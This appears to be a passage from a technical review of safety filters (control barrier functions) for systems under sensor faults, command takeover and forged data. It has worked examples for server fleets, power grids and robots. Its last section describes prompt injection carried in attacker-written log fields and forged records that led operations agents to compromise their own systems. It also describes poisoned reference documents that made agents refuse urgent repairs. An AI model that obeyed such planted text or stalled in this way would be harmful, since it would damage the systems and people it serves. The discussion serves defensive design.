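When the designer knows only that the estimate lies within some distance of the true state, the filter can allow for the worst case. *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems under Faults and Attacks* (Zhang, Li and Clark, 2025) adds two allowances. The first tightens the limit, for example from ten infections to seven if the count may be off by three. The second covers corrections to the estimate as new measurements arrive, which the filter cannot predict because they depend on the unknown error. If the estimator corrects 20% of its error per hour, the correction in this example could be as large as 0.6 infections per hour, and the filter subtracts that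 amount from the predicted change in the margin.

Their model includes random noise, so the result is a probability, and the guaranteed value can be low. By a standard argument, the chance of staying safe for a time T is at least

(starting margin ÷ largest possible margin) × e^(−kT)

where k is the decay rate, as long as the estimation error stays within its bound. For a system that starts with 80% of its largest margin and has k = 0.25 per hour, this guarantees only an 11% chance of staying safe for eight hours, although the real chance may be much higher. The paper prints the largest margin in place of k in the exponent. That appears to be a mistake, because measuring h in different units would then change the probability.

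Late data cause a similar error. *Safety-Critical Control of Compartmental Epidemiological Models with Measurement Delays* (Molnár, Singletary and colleagues, 2020) fitted an infection model to US COVID-19 records and found an 11-day delay between infection and confirmed cases. In March 2020, the infected population grew from a few thousand to more than 100,000 within 11 days, so a controller using the latest figures would have acted on a far smaller outbreak than the real one.

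Molnár and colleagues use a *predictor* that runs the model forward from the last measured state to the present, taking the control actions into account. The controller then applies the barrier condition to the predicted state. In simulation, it kept infections below 200,000 from June 2020 onwards. The predictor used the same equations as the simulation, so it made no significant errors. For an imperfect predictor, they prove that the system stays within a larger set, which grows with the prediction error.

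In the network example, suppose the latest count, taken an hour ago, shows 8% infected, and the agent has cleaned nothing since. With β = 0.5, the predictor calculates that 11.4% are infected now. But if β has risen to 0.8, the true share is 14.7%. How well a predictor corrects for delay therefore depends on how well its model tracks drift.

### Keeping several estimates

If an attacker may have tampered with one of several sensors, a filter can calculate what the state would be without each of them. The *fault-tolerant* barrier functions of Zhang and colleagues do this with a list of possible faults, each affecting a known group of sensors. For each fault, one estimator ignores the sensors in that group. The filter then chooses an action in three steps:

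1. It looks for an action that satisfies the barrier condition for every estimate.
2. If none exists, it compares each pair of estimates that differ by more than a threshold with a third estimate, which ignores both groups of sensors. It discards any estimate that differs from the third by more than half the threshold.
3. If there is still no permitted action, it discards the estimates that fit their own sensor readings worst, one at a time, until there is one.

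The half-threshold protects the correct estimate, which is the one that ignores the attacked sensors. If the errors of the unattacked sensors are small enough, this estimate stays within half the threshold of the third estimate. So when the correct and false estimates differ by more than the full threshold, the false one must be more than half the threshold from the third.

Suppose 85 servers are in service, infections double every hour, and γ = 1. Endpoint software and a network monitor each indicate four infections, but forged login records indicate 20. Each of the three estimators ignores one source and averages the other two. The estimator that ignores the login records gives four, and the other two give 12. With 12 infections, the agent would have to isolate at least seven servers to stay within the limit of ten an hour later, but capacity allows only five, so no action satisfies every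 condition. With a threshold of three, the filter compares the estimates with the network monitor alone and then with the endpoint software alone. Both indicate four, so it discards the estimates of 12 and isolates nothing. If the forged records had shown no infections, the estimate that ignores them would still have been four, and the filter would have had to satisfy the condition based on it.

Zhang and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot with one spare sensor for each position coordinate and added a false offset to one reading. A conventional method identified the faulty sensor but reacted too slowly to keep the robot in its safe region. The fault-tolerant filter kept the robot in that region and brought it to its goal.

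The method requires a complete list of possible faults and assumes that only one of them occurs. After any two groups of sensors are removed, the remaining sensors must still be enough to estimate the state. Many companies collect their alerts in one central system. An intruder who controlled that system could falsify the data from every source at once, leaving no estimator with reliable data that could reveal the attack.

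### Attacks on the controls

An attacker can also take over the commands. Garg, Sanfelice and Cardenas (2022), in *Control barrier function based attack-recovery with provable guarantees*, studied attacks on a known subset of a machine's controls. Their detector uses two successive readings to estimate how fast the safety margin is falling, rather than looking for unusual behaviour. It raises an alarm if, near the edge of the safe region, the margin falls faster than a threshold, with an allowance for error in the estimate. The system then switches to a recovery controller that uses only the secure controls.

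The detector provably catches every attack that could push the system out of its safe set. It may raise false alarms, and it ignores attacks too weak to do so. In a simulated quadrotor, an attacker repeatedly took over one of the four motors for up to 0.93 seconds. With the detector, the drone could no longer control which way it faced but still hovered near its target height of five metres, whereas without the detector it crashed. The drone also crashed under an earlier design that assumed a constant attack, even when there was no attack.

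The proof requires the secure controls to be strong enough to counter anything the attacker does with the others. A company would need to start servers as fast as an intruder could stop them, which is hard because one command can stop hundreds. The detector also needs sensors that the attacker hasn't compromised, and the paper leaves attacks on sensors as an open problem.

Niu, Sahabandu and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Safety for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems via Reactive Software Restart*, assume a stronger attacker, who controls every command and sensor reading once inside. Their defence is to build controllers that crash when an attacker feeds them bad inputs, and then to reload trusted software. The system passes through three periods:

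- the *exploit window*, when the controller works correctly and the attacker is still trying to get in
- the *vulnerability window*, when the attacker is in control
- the *initialization window*, when the controller restarts and nobody is in control

The designer calculates the most margin the system can lose during the vulnerability and initialization windows, and the controller must build up at least that much during each exploit window. In a simulated warehouse, the temperature had to stay between 20 and 30 °C. For it to stay in that range through an attack and the restart afterward, it had to be between about 20.9 and 29.1 °C when the attack began. The exploit window had to be about as long as the vulnerability and initialization windows combined.

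Suppose an intruder who has taken over the remediation agent can stop two servers per minute, the agent crashes within three minutes, and up to two more servers fail during the restart. The fleet could lose eight servers, so the company must have at least 88 in service before each attack. The calculation works for a warehouse because temperature changes slowly. Nothing similar slows the loss of servers, but a hosting platform could limit how many machines anyone may stop per minute. Railway's delay on deletions has a similar effect.

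After a restart, the controller also needs an estimate of the current state. Niu and colleagues store past estimates in memory that the attacker cannot rewrite, and reload one from before the earliest possible compromise. For a company, backups and logs that nobody can alter would serve this purpose. However, a restart wouldn't remove an intruder who still held a valid password, and the exploit window could then be almost zero.

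Another option is to put the filter where the attacker has least access. Mohamed, Kundur and Khalaf (2023), in *On the Use of Safety Critical Control for Cyber-Physical Security*, consider an attacker who corrupts the measurements sent to a power grid's control centre. The false data lead to commands that make a generator's frequency swing until its protective relays disconnect it. Their filter runs at the generator and uses local measurements, which they regard as very hard to tamper with. It predicts the frequency 250 milliseconds ahead and adjusts any command that would trip a relay.

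In a detailed simulation of a small rural grid in Ontario, the filter kept the frequency's rate of change within 5% per second during an attack, whether α was 3 or 20. The lower value left a larger margin below the limit. The filter did not alter commands during a weaker attack or slow recovery from a sudden load or a short circuit. Each correction can also trigger an alarm, which alerts the operator to an attack that other detectors missed.

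A company could apply the same principle to its capacity limit by having the filter check directly whether each server answers requests, instead of relying on the central alert system. Infection is harder to check directly because an infected machine may misreport its condition.

### Choosing a safe set before the attacker moves

Attackers who know a system's limits can plan around them. *Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games* (Athanasopoulos, Laverty and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game in which the defender moves first. The defender chooses how far out to place each side of a flat-sided safe set. The attacker sees this choice, then divides a fixed budget among different kinds of attack.

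The score is the largest distance from every side of the set that the defender can guarantee after one step. If the score is zero or more, the defender can keep the system in the set against every attack within the budget. A negative score measures how far the set falls short. For linear dynamics, Athanasopoulos and colleagues prove that the attacker's best choice is at a corner of the range of possible budgets, so an ordinary optimisation program can find the exact score.

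One calculated example is a power grid with a generator and a battery, scaled so that 1 is the operating limit. The attacker could disturb the frequency or, at twice the cost, the mechanical power.

| What the defender knows before acting | Best rectangular set | Best set overall |
|---|---|---|
| The current disturbance and attack | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Only the current state | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Seeing the attack before responding quadrupled the guaranteed margin. Choosing a better shape helped only when the defender had that information.

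A company also has to commit to one set of limits before the attacker decides what to attack, though some limits may work well against outages and others against infections. If no choice of limits gives the required margin, the calculation proves this, and the designer must change the shape of the safe set, the allowed range of limits or the assumed attacker budget. The certificate does not cover an attacker with a larger budget. Companies have no accepted way to measure that budget for a human intruder, and the linear equations fit a power grid much better than a computer network.

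### Forged alerts and logs

The physical systems above usually have some measurements that an attacker cannot easily change, but IT logs often contain text that the attacker wrote. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that file names, request parameters and browser descriptions come from whoever makes the request, and that an accurate log copies them word for word. The log can therefore carry a prompt injection to any language model that reads it. Decoy files, which defenders plant to attract intruders, increase the risk because intruders can expect a defender to read whatever they leave there.

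*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent security, describes attacks in which specially written requests planted misleading records that led operations agents to compromise their own systems. Cleaning the records before the agent read them blocked the attacks without reducing normal performance.

Checks on an agent's output don't protect against forged records if the checks rely on those same records. *PocketAgents* (2026) describes defence agents whose reports must pass several tests before the system acts on them, including that the action is on an approved list and that its target appears in the records the agent saw. A forged record can make a healthy server look suspicious, and a proposal to isolate that server would pass both tests.

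A barrier filter that reads only numbers cannot follow a hidden instruction, but false numbers can make it too strict or too permissive. Suppose 96 servers are in service, at least 80 must stay in service, and γ = 0.25. If an attacker suppresses the health reports of 13 servers, the filter counts 83 and blocks every isolation, so the intruder can keep spreading. If the attacker makes stopped servers appear healthy, the filter permits isolations that take the fleet below 80. False infection alerts could make the filter require enough cleaning to cause an outage.

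Protecting against one of these errors can make another worse. Suppose an attacker can falsify up to five health reports. The filter subtracts five from its count of healthy servers in case some stopped servers appear healthy. When all reports are accurate, this lowers the count from 96 to 91 and the number of permitted isolations from four to two. If the attacker instead makes five healthy servers appear stopped, the filter counts 91, subtracts five and permits only one isolation.

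*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents for network and IT operations, recommends checking where each record came from and whether anyone has altered it. It also recommends preventing agents from bypassing the checks on their actions, and setting explicit bounds on both unsafe actions and excessive blocking. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* reports a similar proposal, in which the language model can only draft changes and a separate gate decides whether to apply them. To make that decision, the gate would still need evidence that the attacker could not have written.

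Help Net Security also describes attacks that stall incident response by flooding an agent's reference documents with material that makes it refuse to act. Most current benchmarks don't measure how agents behave under such attacks. An agent or filter could therefore score well on untampered data and still block urgent repairs when an attacker controls what it reads.
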